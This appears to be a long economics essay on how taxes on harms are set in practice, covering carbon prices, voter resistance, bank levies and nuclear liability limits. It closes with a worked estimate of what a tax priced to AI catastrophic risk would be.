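Firms may also lobby for a different kind of policy. In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would rather tax it. According to Yohe's summary, they answered that the regulated firms prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them.

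The 40,000-ton limit on brickmaking shows why firms might prefer a quota to a tax. If the government divides the quota among existing brickmakers and bars new ones, the existing firms keep the $800,000 a year that a tax would send to the treasury. They wouldn't earn that money in an unregulated market, so they would prefer the limit even to no policy.

Free pollution permits work in much the same way, which helps explain why they are so common. The argument fits technical standards less well, because a fuel economy rule, for example, can raise a carmaker's costs without limiting how many cars it sells.

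The cost of regulations is also hard for the public to see. Jenkins (2019), in *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short*, argues that politicians prefer policies that avoid direct, visible costs to organised groups and spread the expense through general taxes or compliance with regulations. He expects the strongest opposition to carbon prices from firms whose assets would lose the most value, such as coal-burning utilities and oil refiners, especially in industries with a few dominant companies. The people who would benefit are much harder to organise because they are spread across the world and generations.

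### What voters say they would pay

People who favour cutting pollution often oppose paying for it. In a 2006 *Time* poll cited by Kroll (2017), 87% of respondents thought the government should encourage power plants to cut emissions, and 85% wanted action to reduce petrol use by cars. Only 31% supported a higher fuel tax, and 19% supported a higher electricity tax.

In a 2014 paper, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Real-World Barriers to Carbon Pricing*, Jenkins used survey answers to estimate how much American households would pay per ton of carbon dioxide to combat climate change. Households were willing to pay $80 to $200 a year. The average household was responsible for about 34 tons a year, including emissions from making the things it bought, and state averages ranged from 25 to 48 tons. Dividing the annual payment by annual emissions gives roughly $2 to $8 a ton, or about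 $3 to $12 in today's money.

A carbon price of $10 per ton would cost a household $250 to $500 a year before it reduced its emissions, which is more than most voters said they would accept. At EPA's estimate of $270 per ton, a household responsible for 34 tons would pay about $9,000 a year before receiving any of the revenue back. US emissions have fallen since the period Jenkins's data covers, but not nearly enough to bring these costs down to what most voters said they would accept.

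This implies a political ceiling, the highest rate that a legislature can enact and keep, regardless of the estimated harm. The table compares this ceiling with the lobbying formula at an enacted share of one third.

| Estimated harm per ton | Tax at a third of the harm | Tax under an $8 ceiling | Enacted share under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | $17 | $8 | 0.16 |
| $190 | $63 | $8 | 0.04 |
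| $1,200 | $400 | $8 | 0.01 |

Jenkins thinks it is rational for people to offer to pay less than the full social cost, because most of the benefit goes to future generations and poorer countries, and no one can be sure that others will also act. But even the top of this range is less than a third of the $39 of damage that a ton may do to the United States alone. Some of that damage will fall on Americans not yet born, which may be why today's voters discount it so heavily.

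The ceiling also varies widely among countries. Sweden's carbon tax averages $62 a ton over all the country's emissions. Swedes emit a little over 4 tons each, so the tax comes to more than $250 per person a year, although firms pay part of it. In the 2010s, Americans said they would pay less than that per household.

### Two votes in Washington State

Surveys measure support for hypothetical taxes, so real votes are better evidence. Washington State, one of the most liberal in the country, held the first two popular votes on a carbon tax in the United States. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor studied both in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019).

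| | 2016 measure | 2018 measure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | $15 a ton, $25 after six months | $15 a ton |
| Later increases | 3.5% a year, up to $100 | $2 a year until the state met its climate goals |
| Use of the revenue | Lower sales and business taxes, payments to low-income workers | Mainly clean energy, water and forests |
| Spending by supporters | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending by opponents | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
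| Votes in favour | 40.8% | 43.4% |

Anderson and colleagues compared precincts' votes on a carbon tax with their ideology, measured by their votes on other ballot measures, such as a higher minimum wage and stricter gun laws. Ideology explained about 90% of the variation in support for the tax. Long car commutes and large homes, which make a carbon tax more expensive for residents, explained little.

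Cost could have lowered support everywhere, even though it couldn't explain why some precincts were much more favourable than others. It couldn't explain those differences because the estimated cost, which averaged $266 per person a year, varied little from place to place. Anderson and colleagues used the small differences in cost to estimate how much voters disliked paying, and concluded that cost was decisive for the average voter. This estimate is less certain than the election results, because commuters and owners of large homes may differ from other voters in ways the data don't capture.

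Voters also seemed to give the 2016 measure no credit for its tax cuts. Based on an estimate of how much voters value a dollar, the average precinct valued everything in the measure except the carbon tax's cost at −$64 to −$80. In 2018 the figure was $3 to $16. An earlier national survey had found that Americans would pay an average of $177 a year for a carbon tax.

Surveys overstated support for Washington's 2018 carbon tax. *It's Ideology, Stupid* (Marinescu, Anderson and Shor, 2019) describes an online survey of about 4,000 Americans, taken just before the results came in. After adjustments to make the sample representative, the survey predicted House votes very accurately, but it predicted 66% support for the tax in Washington, 23 points too high.

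Even within the survey, people in Washington were 20 percentage points less likely to support the tax than similar people in other states. On 11 other environmental questions, such as whether to rejoin the Kyoto climate treaty, their support was about the same as everyone else's. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to the two campaigns. That conclusion rests on one state, but when they repeated the comparison for every other state, Washington's gap was the most extreme.

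The Washington campaigns connect the lobbying and voter explanations. A refiners' trade group was among the top funders of the 2016 "no" campaign, according to Eos' *Carbon Tax Initiative Fails in Washington State*. In 2018, opponents spent nearly twice as much as supporters. In California, measures that start with 51% support end with about 40% when opponents spend twice as much as supporters. The "no" campaign described the 2018 Washington measure as a $2.3 billion energy tax and spent about 1.4% of that sum to defeat it. Industry can apparently lower the limit on tax rates quite cheaply by persuading voters instead of politicians.

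Anderson and colleagues also applied their results to other states. In the 2019 draft, they estimated that only Vermont would have passed the 2018 measure, with 50.2% in favor, but Vermont has no system for such votes. In the 2022 revision, they forecast that none of these states would pass either tax.

### Voting against a tax that makes everyone richer

Opponents of a real-world carbon tax may simply expect to lose money. Laboratory experiments can remove that reason for opposition. In *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation*, Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll had 95 people trade in groups of five and cast 855 votes on policies.

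In one experiment, people in groups of five could buy units of an imaginary good for 38 tokens each. The first unit was worth 85 tokens to the buyer, and each further unit was worth less. Every purchase cost each of the other four people 3 tokens, or 12 in total. Without a policy, a self-interested buyer bought six units and ended a round with 55 tokens. A 12-token tax, with the revenue shared equally, made it best to buy four units and raised everyone's payoff to 70 tokens. About half of the voters still opposed the tax.

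The voters were averse to purchase limits as well as taxes. Compared with the tax, support was about 13 percentage points higher for an equivalent subsidy for not buying and about 21 points lower for a limit of four units each, even though all three policies gave the same payoff in theory. Making the limit half as strict raised support for it by 22 points, while halving the tax rate raised support for the tax by 10 points.

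The tax was worth only an extra 15 cents a round, so people could vote carelessly or express a general dislike of interference at almost no cost. The experiment also provided no evidence that voters naturally prefer rules to taxes. Outside the laboratory, rules may be more popular because people notice their cost less.

The policy's name has had inconsistent effects on support. *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?* (Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry, 2011) found that calling a charge a "tax" could significantly reduce support, whereas in the later, similar experiment the word slightly increased it.

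### Rebates and earmarked revenue

Returning the revenue to the public can make a higher tax rate politically acceptable only if people believe they will receive the money. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people in early 2019, during the yellow vest protests (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). They asked about a carbon tax of €50 a ton whose revenue would give every adult €110 a year. By their calculations, about 70% of people would gain, but only 14% expected to. About 70% rejected the policy and 10% accepted it.

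The few people who came to believe that they would gain from the tax, or that it would work, became much more favourable to it. Opponents tended to dismiss good news about the tax, including an estimate that their household would gain from it.

*Fighting Climate Change* (2025), a larger survey by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, had more hopeful results. It covered 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for a climate policy depended mainly on whether people believed it would cut emissions and how they thought it would affect poor households and their own. A video explaining how policies work raised support, while one that only described the damage from climate change did not. But respondents saw the videos outside a campaign, and Washington's experience suggests that some of the gain would disappear once opponents started advertising.

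In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), Matto Mildenberger and colleagues studied rebates that people were actually receiving, which gives better evidence than a survey about a hypothetical rebate. They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before and after the federal carbon charge began, and also surveyed Swiss residents. Many people in both countries didn't know about the rebates or underestimated them. Telling people the true amount raised support only modestly in Switzerland and may have lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. These results suggest that rebates do little for support once a tax has become a party issue. Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025 despite the rebates.

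Earmarking the revenue for popular projects may win slightly more support than using it to cut other taxes. Washington's 2018 measure, which promised green spending, did 3.4 points better in the more liberal precincts than the 2016 measure, which promised tax cuts, and 0.7 points worse in the more conservative ones. The opposition was also far better funded in 2018, so the true benefit of green spending may have been larger. In Kallbekken and colleagues' experiments, returning revenue to narrower groups seemed to raise support, but *Pigouvian tax aversion and inequity aversion in the lab* (Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry, 2010) found that sharing it unequally reduced support. A government would find it hard to target the money without making its distribution look unfair.

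People still object to a tax when it is combined with a popular subsidy. *Can Policy Packaging Help Overcome Pigouvian Tax Aversion?* (Andreassen, Kallbekken and Rosendahl, 2023) reports an online experiment in which support for the combination was the average of support for each part.

### Support after a tax begins

Stockholm tried a congestion charge from January to July 2006, though most residents opposed it beforehand. Traffic across the boundary of the charging zone fell by about a fifth, and in September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. It became permanent in 2007, and about two thirds of respondents supported it in later polls.

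Washington State's legislature created a carbon permit market without a popular vote, and the market opened in 2023. In November 2024, about 62% of voters rejected a proposal to repeal it.

A preference for existing policy could explain part of both results. Voters who are unsure about a policy have a reason to reject it when it is proposed and to keep it once it is in force. But Australia, Canada and British Columbia all abandoned carbon prices that had been in force for years, so familiarity isn't enough to keep a carbon price in place. Stockholm's drivers could see emptier streets within weeks, whereas people who pay a carbon tax see its cost on every fuel bill but can't see the damage it prevents. Stockholm is therefore better evidence about congestion charges than about carbon taxes.

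### Whether rates follow the estimates

If legislatures set carbon prices at a constant share of the estimated harm, those prices should have risen sharply after 2023, when EPA's central estimate went from $51 to $190. The US had no federal carbon price to raise, but Canada had a carbon charge and adopted EPA's new figures in April 2023. For two more years the charge followed a schedule that predated those figures, and then the government set it to zero.

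Prices worldwide show the same pattern. In 2016 the average price on covered emissions was at least 20% of the official US damage estimate at the time. The price has since risen by about half after inflation, but it is only 8% of the EPA's newer estimate. Most of the rise came from the EU, which tightened its cap to meet emissions targets, not because it had revised a damage estimate.

Even before EPA's revision, Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery (2016) found that willingness to pay for carbon was well below central estimates of its social cost. An article for the International Association for Energy Economics (2016), drawing on their work, reported that the gap between carbon prices and any plausible estimate of that cost had widened over time and that carbon prices appeared to have an upper limit.

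The test is far from conclusive. Politicians may not believe a new estimate, and the Trump administration rejected EPA's outright. Three years is also a short time in tax policy. And rates sometimes respond to news about harm, as state cigarette taxes did after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking. Still, for carbon, a slowly rising ceiling fits the evidence much better than a constant share. If that is right, better estimates of climate damage will mostly widen the measured gap.

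### Taxes that reach or pass the estimate

The highest tax voters will accept depends on how many of them pay it. A pack-a-day smoker in the United States pays about $1,100 a year in cigarette tax, several times what households said they would pay for climate policy. But only around one in ten American adults now smokes, compared with 42% in 1965, so most voters can support a higher tax without paying it. Many of them also disapprove of smoking, and some smokers want help quitting. More than half of American adults drink alcohol, which may be why legislatures have let beer taxes fall while raising cigarette taxes.

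Aidt's full model gives a similar result for industries. Organised groups want a low tax on themselves and a high tax on everyone else, which would cut pollution and raise revenue they share in. Suppose a product sells for $100 and does $20 of harm, half the population owns a stake in an organised industry, and the government gives welfare a weight of 5. If supply is proportional to price, an organised industry pays $12 and an unorganised one pays about $27, so the enacted shares are 0.6 and 1.33. Sweden fits this pattern to some extent, since its drivers pay almost twice as much per ton as its steelworks. If every industry were organised and every voter owned a stake in one, the lobbies' influence would cancel out and each industry would pay a tax equal to its harm.

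The need for revenue can also push a tax past the estimate. Suppose the government gives each dollar of revenue an extra weight of *v*, beyond its value to society. Raising the tax by a dollar brings in *x*(1 − *e*), because emissions fall. The formula then becomes:

*t* = *d* × *ae* / (*ae* + *f* − *v*(1 − *e*))

With *a* at 1, *e* at 0.5 and firms bearing a fifth of the tax, the enacted share reaches 1 when *v* is 0.4 and 1.25 when *v* is 0.6. A fairly modest desire for revenue is enough to bring the share to 1 if customers bear most of the tax and keep buying. Both conditions hold for petrol, which is consistent with Britain's high fuel duty in 2000. They also hold in the United States, but *v* is probably much smaller there because most fuel tax revenue can only be spent on roads.

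## What banks and nuclear operators are charged for rare disasters

Carbon, petrol, alcohol and tobacco cause harm steadily, so a government can collect the tax a little at a time from people who can afford it. A bank or a nuclear power station may cause outsiders no serious harm for fifty years and then cause more damage than its owners could ever pay for. Governments charge something for this risk, but they rely much more on rules that make the disaster less likely.

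### A payer can't owe more than it owns

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the law makes the company pay for all the damage afterwards, it can still lose only the $10 billion it owns, so its expected payment is $10 million a year. Under unlimited liability, the company is therefore charged for only 1% of the expected harm, and by the squared rule 98% of the original loss remains. The share charged is the company's wealth divided by the damage, so it shrinks as the possible disaster grows.

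A government can avoid this problem by charging in advance. A tax of $1 billion a year covers the expected harm, provided the company earns enough to pay it. If it doesn't, the tax puts the company out of business, just as a full tax on chlordecone would have ended its use. Compulsory insurance also charges the company in advance, but it covers harm only up to the value of the insurers' assets.

Charging in advance also has a drawback, because a tax authority has to estimate the odds of a disaster that may never have happened before, while a court can measure the damage after one.

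### A tax on each bank's part in a crisis

A bank's capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. One bank's failure does little harm to the wider economy if other banks have plenty of capital. When Barings failed in 1995, the Dutch bank ING bought it and took on its debts. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, other banks were also short of capital and cut lending to firms and households with no connection to Lehman.

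Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, proposed a tax that reflects this difference. Leaving out a fixed sum and adjustments for the cost of capital and of public money, it is:

tax = *chance that the bank fails* × *expected losses that the government has guaranteed* + *chance of a crisis* × *the bank's expected shortfall in a crisis* × *harm per dollar of shortfall*

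A crisis here means that the total capital of all banks has fallen below a set fraction of their total assets. A bank's shortfall is how far its capital is below the same fraction of its own assets.

Suppose banks need capital equal to 8% of their assets, the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, and each dollar of shortfall costs the rest of the economy $3. Two banks each have $200 billion of assets, so each needs $16 billion of capital. The first lends on property, as most other banks do, and would have only $6 billion left in a crisis. Its shortfall would be $10 billion, so the second part of its tax is $600 million a year. The second bank is just as likely to fail, but its losses tend to come when other banks are doing well. It would have $15 billion left in a crisis, a shortfall of $1 billion, so the second part of its tax is $60 million a year.

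The first bank can reduce its tax by raising more capital, since each extra dollar saves it 6 cents a year. If a dollar of capital costs 3 cents a year more than a dollar of borrowing, the bank will raise another $10 billion, which adds $300 million a year to its funding costs but saves $600 million in tax.

Acharya and colleagues tried to predict which banks would run short of capital from each firm's average share price fall on the worst 5% of market days and its leverage, meaning its assets relative to its capital. On data from the year to June 2007, their ranking put Bear Stearns first, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. All five had collapsed, been sold or come under government control by the end of 2008. The researchers chose the weights on their measures to fit what happened in the crisis, so the ranking is weaker evidence of predictive power than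 it would otherwise be. But even without the weights, Bear Stearns had the highest leverage of any large American financial firm and the third-largest losses on the worst days.

Acharya and colleagues estimated how much each bank would lose in a crisis. To set a tax rate, a government would also need the probability of a crisis and the harm per dollar of shortfall, which are the hardest parts to estimate for any rare disaster.

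### What governments charged after 2008

Lenders accept less interest from a bank if they expect the government to rescue it. The IMF (2014) estimated how much banks save this way by comparing the price of insurance against a bank's default with the price implied by its shares. Rescues usually protect lenders more than shareholders, so the difference indicates what the expected rescue is worth. The IMF also made an estimate from credit ratings. Together, the two methods put the saving in 2013 at about 0.15% of liabilities a year in the United States, 0.2–0.6% in Britain and 0.6–0.9% in the euro area.

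Big banks paid less to borrow than smaller banks with similar leverage, though some bankers dismissed the saving as negligible. A simple comparison of bond yields seemed to support the bankers, because it showed big American banks paying more than smaller ones for most of the previous decade. The IMF replied that big banks borrow more relative to their capital and for longer periods.

Several European countries, including Britain, Germany and Sweden, introduced levies on bank liabilities after the crisis, but the US Congress never passed the "crisis responsibility fee" that the Obama administration proposed in 2010. The British levy began in 2011 and charges short-term debt at twice the rate of long-term debt, which makes sense because short-term lenders can leave quickly in a panic. *Schedule 19 The bank levy* (2011) exempts the first £20 billion of a bank's liabilities.

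| British bank levy | Short-term liabilities | Long-term liabilities and equity |
|---|---|---|
| First rates announced, for 2011 | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| 2013 | 0.13% | 0.065% |
| From April 2015 | 0.21% | 0.105% |
| 2016 | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Since 2021 | 0.10% | 0.05% |

In 2013 the levy was between 11% and 65% of the IMF's estimate for Britain, depending on the type of debt and the method. The IMF also calculated that, if a crisis came every 30 years, a levy of 0.15–0.3% on liabilities other than deposits would cover the cost of the guarantee. It described the levies then in force as small by comparison.

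Even a levy that matched the value of the guarantee would be too low, because the guarantee covers only what the government might pay a bank's lenders. Studies cited by Acharya and colleagues put the total cost of a banking crisis at 10–20% of a year's GDP. If a crisis happens once every 30 years, the expected cost is 0.3–0.7% of GDP a year. The British levy will raise £1.4 billion in 2025–26, or 0.05% of national income, according to *Bank levy*, a guide from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. That is roughly 7–15% of the expected annual cost.

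The need for revenue seems to have influenced the bank levy's rates more than risk did. The OBR reports that receipts repeatedly fell short of forecasts because banks' taxable liabilities were smaller than expected and then shrank, so the government kept raising the rate. A decline in the taxed activity is not a reason to raise a Pigouvian rate. From 2016 the government cut the levy in stages, and since 2021 it has exempted British banks' overseas business.

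The government replaced some of the levy with an 8% surcharge on bank profits. It cut the rate to 3% from April 2023, according to *Amendments to the surcharge on banking companies* (2021). In October 2026 it announced a rise to 6% for 15 months from January 2027, according to EY's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). CNA's *UK budget lifts bank tax to offset surging energy bills* (2026) reports that the increase will help pay for support with energy bills. The surcharge prices risk poorly because it taxes profit at the same rate however much risk the bank took to earn it.

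### Capital requirements

Instead of taxing banks to make them allow for a crisis, governments could require them to buy insurance or to hold capital based on their systemic risk (Pedersen 2018). In the example above, requiring the first bank to raise $10 billion of capital would have the same effect as the tax. It would also reduce the insolvency problem directly, because the bank would have more capital relative to its potential losses.

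After the financial crisis, governments mostly chose to make banks hold more capital. International rules required banks to hold the strongest kind of capital equal to at least 7% of their risk-weighted assets, including a buffer, and the most important global banks to hold a further 1–3.5%. When American regulators adopted a stricter limit on leverage in July 2013, the cost of insuring big American banks' debt fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The IMF attributed the fall to a lower expected chance that the banks would fail.

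The IMF concluded that preventive measures had worked well and that more capital should be the main priority. Levies appeared to help a little by encouraging banks to borrow less. The evidence for capital rules isn't conclusive, since banks would have rebuilt some of their capital without them. The rules also did little to change what lenders expected to happen if a bank got into trouble. For an American bank already in distress, the IMF still valued government support at 0.75% of liabilities, five times the figure for an average big bank.

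### Liability for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act has limited the liability of American nuclear operators since 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If damage to the public exceeds that, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion.

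The operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year toward their shares, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the limit, and the law doesn't say where the money would come from.

Nuclear operators pay little for this insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens, and so far no accident has reached it. The largest payout was about $71 million, for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

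Damage from a worse accident could easily exceed the limit. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, about half of the damage. If a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, the limit would cover 18%.

The operator responsible would pay very little of this directly. Its insurer would pay the first $500 million, and the operator would contribute $166 million to the second layer, the same as every other reactor's owner. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably a stronger incentive to prevent accidents. The pool also gives operators a reason to worry about safety at each other's plants.

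Liability limits for small reactors are even further from any measure of harm. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Reactors this small don't join the pool, so one policy of at most $74 million could cover the whole plant. The federal government would pay for damage above the policy, up to a total of $560 million. A single large reactor produces about twice as much power as such a plant, but its liability limit is 29 times as high.

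### How large the nuclear subsidy is

The liability limit is worth the chance of a severe accident multiplied by the damage above the limit. For an accident that does $100 billion of damage, the value per reactor each year is:

| Chance of the accident, per reactor-year | Expected damage | Covered by the two layers | Left to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | $16,000 | $84,000 |
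| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $160,000 | $840,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1.6 million | $8.4 million |

The enacted share is 0.16 in every row, because the odds affect the payment and the damage equally. It would be higher for smaller accidents and 1 for any accident within the limit.

Published estimates of the subsidy vary just as widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor-year under the rules of the time. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. After adjustment for inflation, the two lower estimates correspond to odds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 in the table, and the highest corresponds to much worse odds.

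Dubin and Rothwell worked from insurance premiums, which provide little information about the worst accidents. Today's annual premium is 0.22% of the $500 million it insures. At the same rate, $90 billion of cover would cost almost $200 million a year, but the true cost must be far lower because very large accidents are much rarer than small ones. How much lower depends on how quickly the probability of an accident falls as damage rises, which can't be determined from premiums for the first $500 million.

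Even the larger estimates are small compared with the value of the electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $8.4 million is about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

A briefing from the American Nuclear Society, which supports the industry, described the insurance as coming "at no cost to the public or the government", according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*. That is true of the payments so far, but a guarantee has value even if nobody has claimed on it.

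A better defence of the limit is that removing it might not help victims. A utility worth $10 billion could pay no more than that, which is less than the pool provides. The Act also requires operators to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, and money can arrive quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The subsidy is therefore smaller than these estimates suggest when compared with unlimited liability and bankrupt operators, but not when compared with a tax on the full expected harm.

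### How much risk the rules leave

A low charge does little damage if safety rules have already removed most of the risk. The loss from not taxing a harm rises with the square of the expected harm, so safety rules that cut the harm to a tenth cut the loss to a hundredth. An additional tax would then raise little money and change few decisions.

This argument seems fairly strong for American nuclear power. Operators build thick containment structures and backup cooling systems because they can't get a licence without them, and a charge of a few million dollars a year would give them much less reason to do so. If the chance of a severe accident is really 1 in 100,000, the missing charge is under $1 million per reactor.

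But a good safety record can't establish odds that low. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a disaster on the scale of Fukushima. If the true chance were 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, there would still be a 37% chance of a record that clean, and the public would be bearing about $21 million of risk per reactor-year that operators aren't charged for. Engineers estimate much lower odds, but their calculations can miss failures nobody thought of.

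The argument is weaker for banks. If capital rules have cut the chance of a crisis from 1 in 30 to 1 in 100 a year, Britain's levy still covers only a quarter to a half of the expected cost. Legislatures can also loosen rules, as they can cut taxes. In 2018 Congress relaxed the requirements for medium-sized American banks. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading.

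## What a tax priced to AI catastrophic risk would be

A tax on catastrophic risk from AI would follow the same rule as a tax on smoke from brick kilns. The government would estimate how much one more unit of activity raises the chance of a catastrophe, multiply that by the loss, and charge that amount for each unit. It would have to collect the money in advance, because a developer, like a bank or a reactor owner, could never pay for the damage afterwards, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay.

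### What a 1% risk is worth

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this figure to work out how much a country should spend on making AI safer. For comparison, Covid-19 had a death rate of around 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

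The size of the tax depends on how much risk the spending it funds can remove. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending more than this isn't worthwhile because each further dollar removes less risk and takes more from people's living standards.

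| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations get some weight | 29.5% |

Nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, and a reader who thinks AI safety research achieves very little would put more weight on the runs where the best level was zero. The high spending results don't depend on any concern for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly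 argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

Jones's percentages are estimates of how much to spend on reducing a risk, so they aren't tax rates. A Pigouvian tax charges whoever creates the risk. With a 1% risk, the first dollar of safety spending in Jones's model buys about $3 of benefit. With a 0.1% risk it buys about 30 cents, so the best spending is zero. But the tax wouldn't be zero, because a company that adds a 0.1% risk still imposes an expected loss of $10,000 on every American. The company can avoid imposing that loss by not building the system, even if safety research achieves little. A tax on the risk also gives the company a reason to pay for safety research itself whenever the research costs less than the tax it saves.

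### The charge for one training programme

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's programme to train a new AI model raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the 340 million Americans, the expected loss is 340,000 lives. At $10 million per life, the tax would be $3.4 trillion.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualized revenue (a yearly figure projected from recent subscriptions and usage) of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Paying the charge would take 68 years of revenue at that rate. Nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe, so the table varies it by factors of ten.

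| Added chance of extinction | Expected American deaths | Charge | Multiple of OpenAI's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 million | $34 trillion | 680 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $340 billion | 6.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | $34 billion | 0.68 |
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | $3.4 billion | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10 million | 34 | $340 million | 0.007 |

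The charge for an added risk of 1 in 68,000 equals a year of OpenAI's revenue. A company's market value is a more generous measure because it reflects all the profits that investors expect. Landymore reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The charge on a single programme that added a risk of 1 in 2,300 would equal that valuation.

These sums count only American deaths. Leaving out harm to foreigners cuts the carbon estimate by about 86% and brings it close to what governments charge. For AI, it makes much less difference to whether a programme goes ahead, because the American losses alone are enough to stop one at any of the higher probabilities. The charge would be roughly four times as large if foreign lives counted in proportion to income, as in EPA's carbon estimate, and about 24 times as large if every life counted as $10 million.

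The value of a statistical life probably understates the loss as well. Economists estimate it from the small risks people accept for themselves, such as those of a dangerous job, so it doesn't measure what people would pay to prevent everyone else from dying too.

### When the tax exceeds everything there is to tax

Some estimates of harm are larger than anyone could pay. Tol set two limits for carbon. The first is the world's entire income, which in 2019 came to $11,571 per ton of carbon emitted, or about $3,150 per ton of carbon dioxide. People could not have paid more than that to avoid the damage. The second is based on tax revenue. Governments collected 13.8% of the world's income in tax, and a carbon tax of about $430 per ton of carbon dioxide would have raised the same amount if emissions had not changed. Tol calls this the "Leviathan tax" because it could replace every other tax,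 and a higher one would make the public sector grow. It was about $410 for the United States but only about $110 for China, well below EPA's $190.

An AI programme could easily reach the same limits. The US federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year, and a programme that added 0.15 percentage points of extinction risk would owe that much in tax. If it added 0.85 points, it would owe a year's US GDP.

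Ability to pay doesn't strictly limit the harm, though. People could pay for a one-off reduction in risk out of savings and future earnings as well as this year's income, and the harm keeps growing with the risk even after that money runs out. Someone who owns $100,000 can't pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, but might well refuse $1 million to accept one. Tol's limits are more useful as a warning that, for large risks, multiplying $10 million by a probability no longer gives a sum that people would pay.

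The revenue limit also works differently for AI. A country can't stop burning fuel overnight, so a very high carbon tax would at first raise a lot of money. But a company can choose not to run a training programme, and if the tax is more than the programme could ever earn, it won't run it and the government will collect nothing. The tax then works as a ban, which is the correct result if the estimate of harm is right.

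So a tax won't reliably fund safety. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would raise money only if the rate were low enough for companies to keep buying the chips.

A tax that works as a ban also doesn't need to be anywhere near the estimated harm. If a programme is worth $50 billion and does $3.4 trillion of expected harm, a tax of just over $50 billion stops it, which is an enacted share of about 0.015. None of the loss would remain, whereas the squared rule would give a remaining loss of 97%. That rule assumes that each extra dollar of tax prevents a few more purchases, but here there is only one decision, whether to go ahead with the programme.

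A tax still differs from a ban because a company could escape most of it by showing that its system is safe. At an added risk of 1 in 10 million, the charge is $340 million, which a large developer could pay. But someone would have to judge whether the company had shown this, and a government able to make that judgment could approve or refuse each programme instead.

### Nobody agrees on the probability

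Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among AI's external costs but call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates cover AI as a whole, but the tax would have to be based on the much smaller share of the risk that one programme adds, which the survey doesn't provide.

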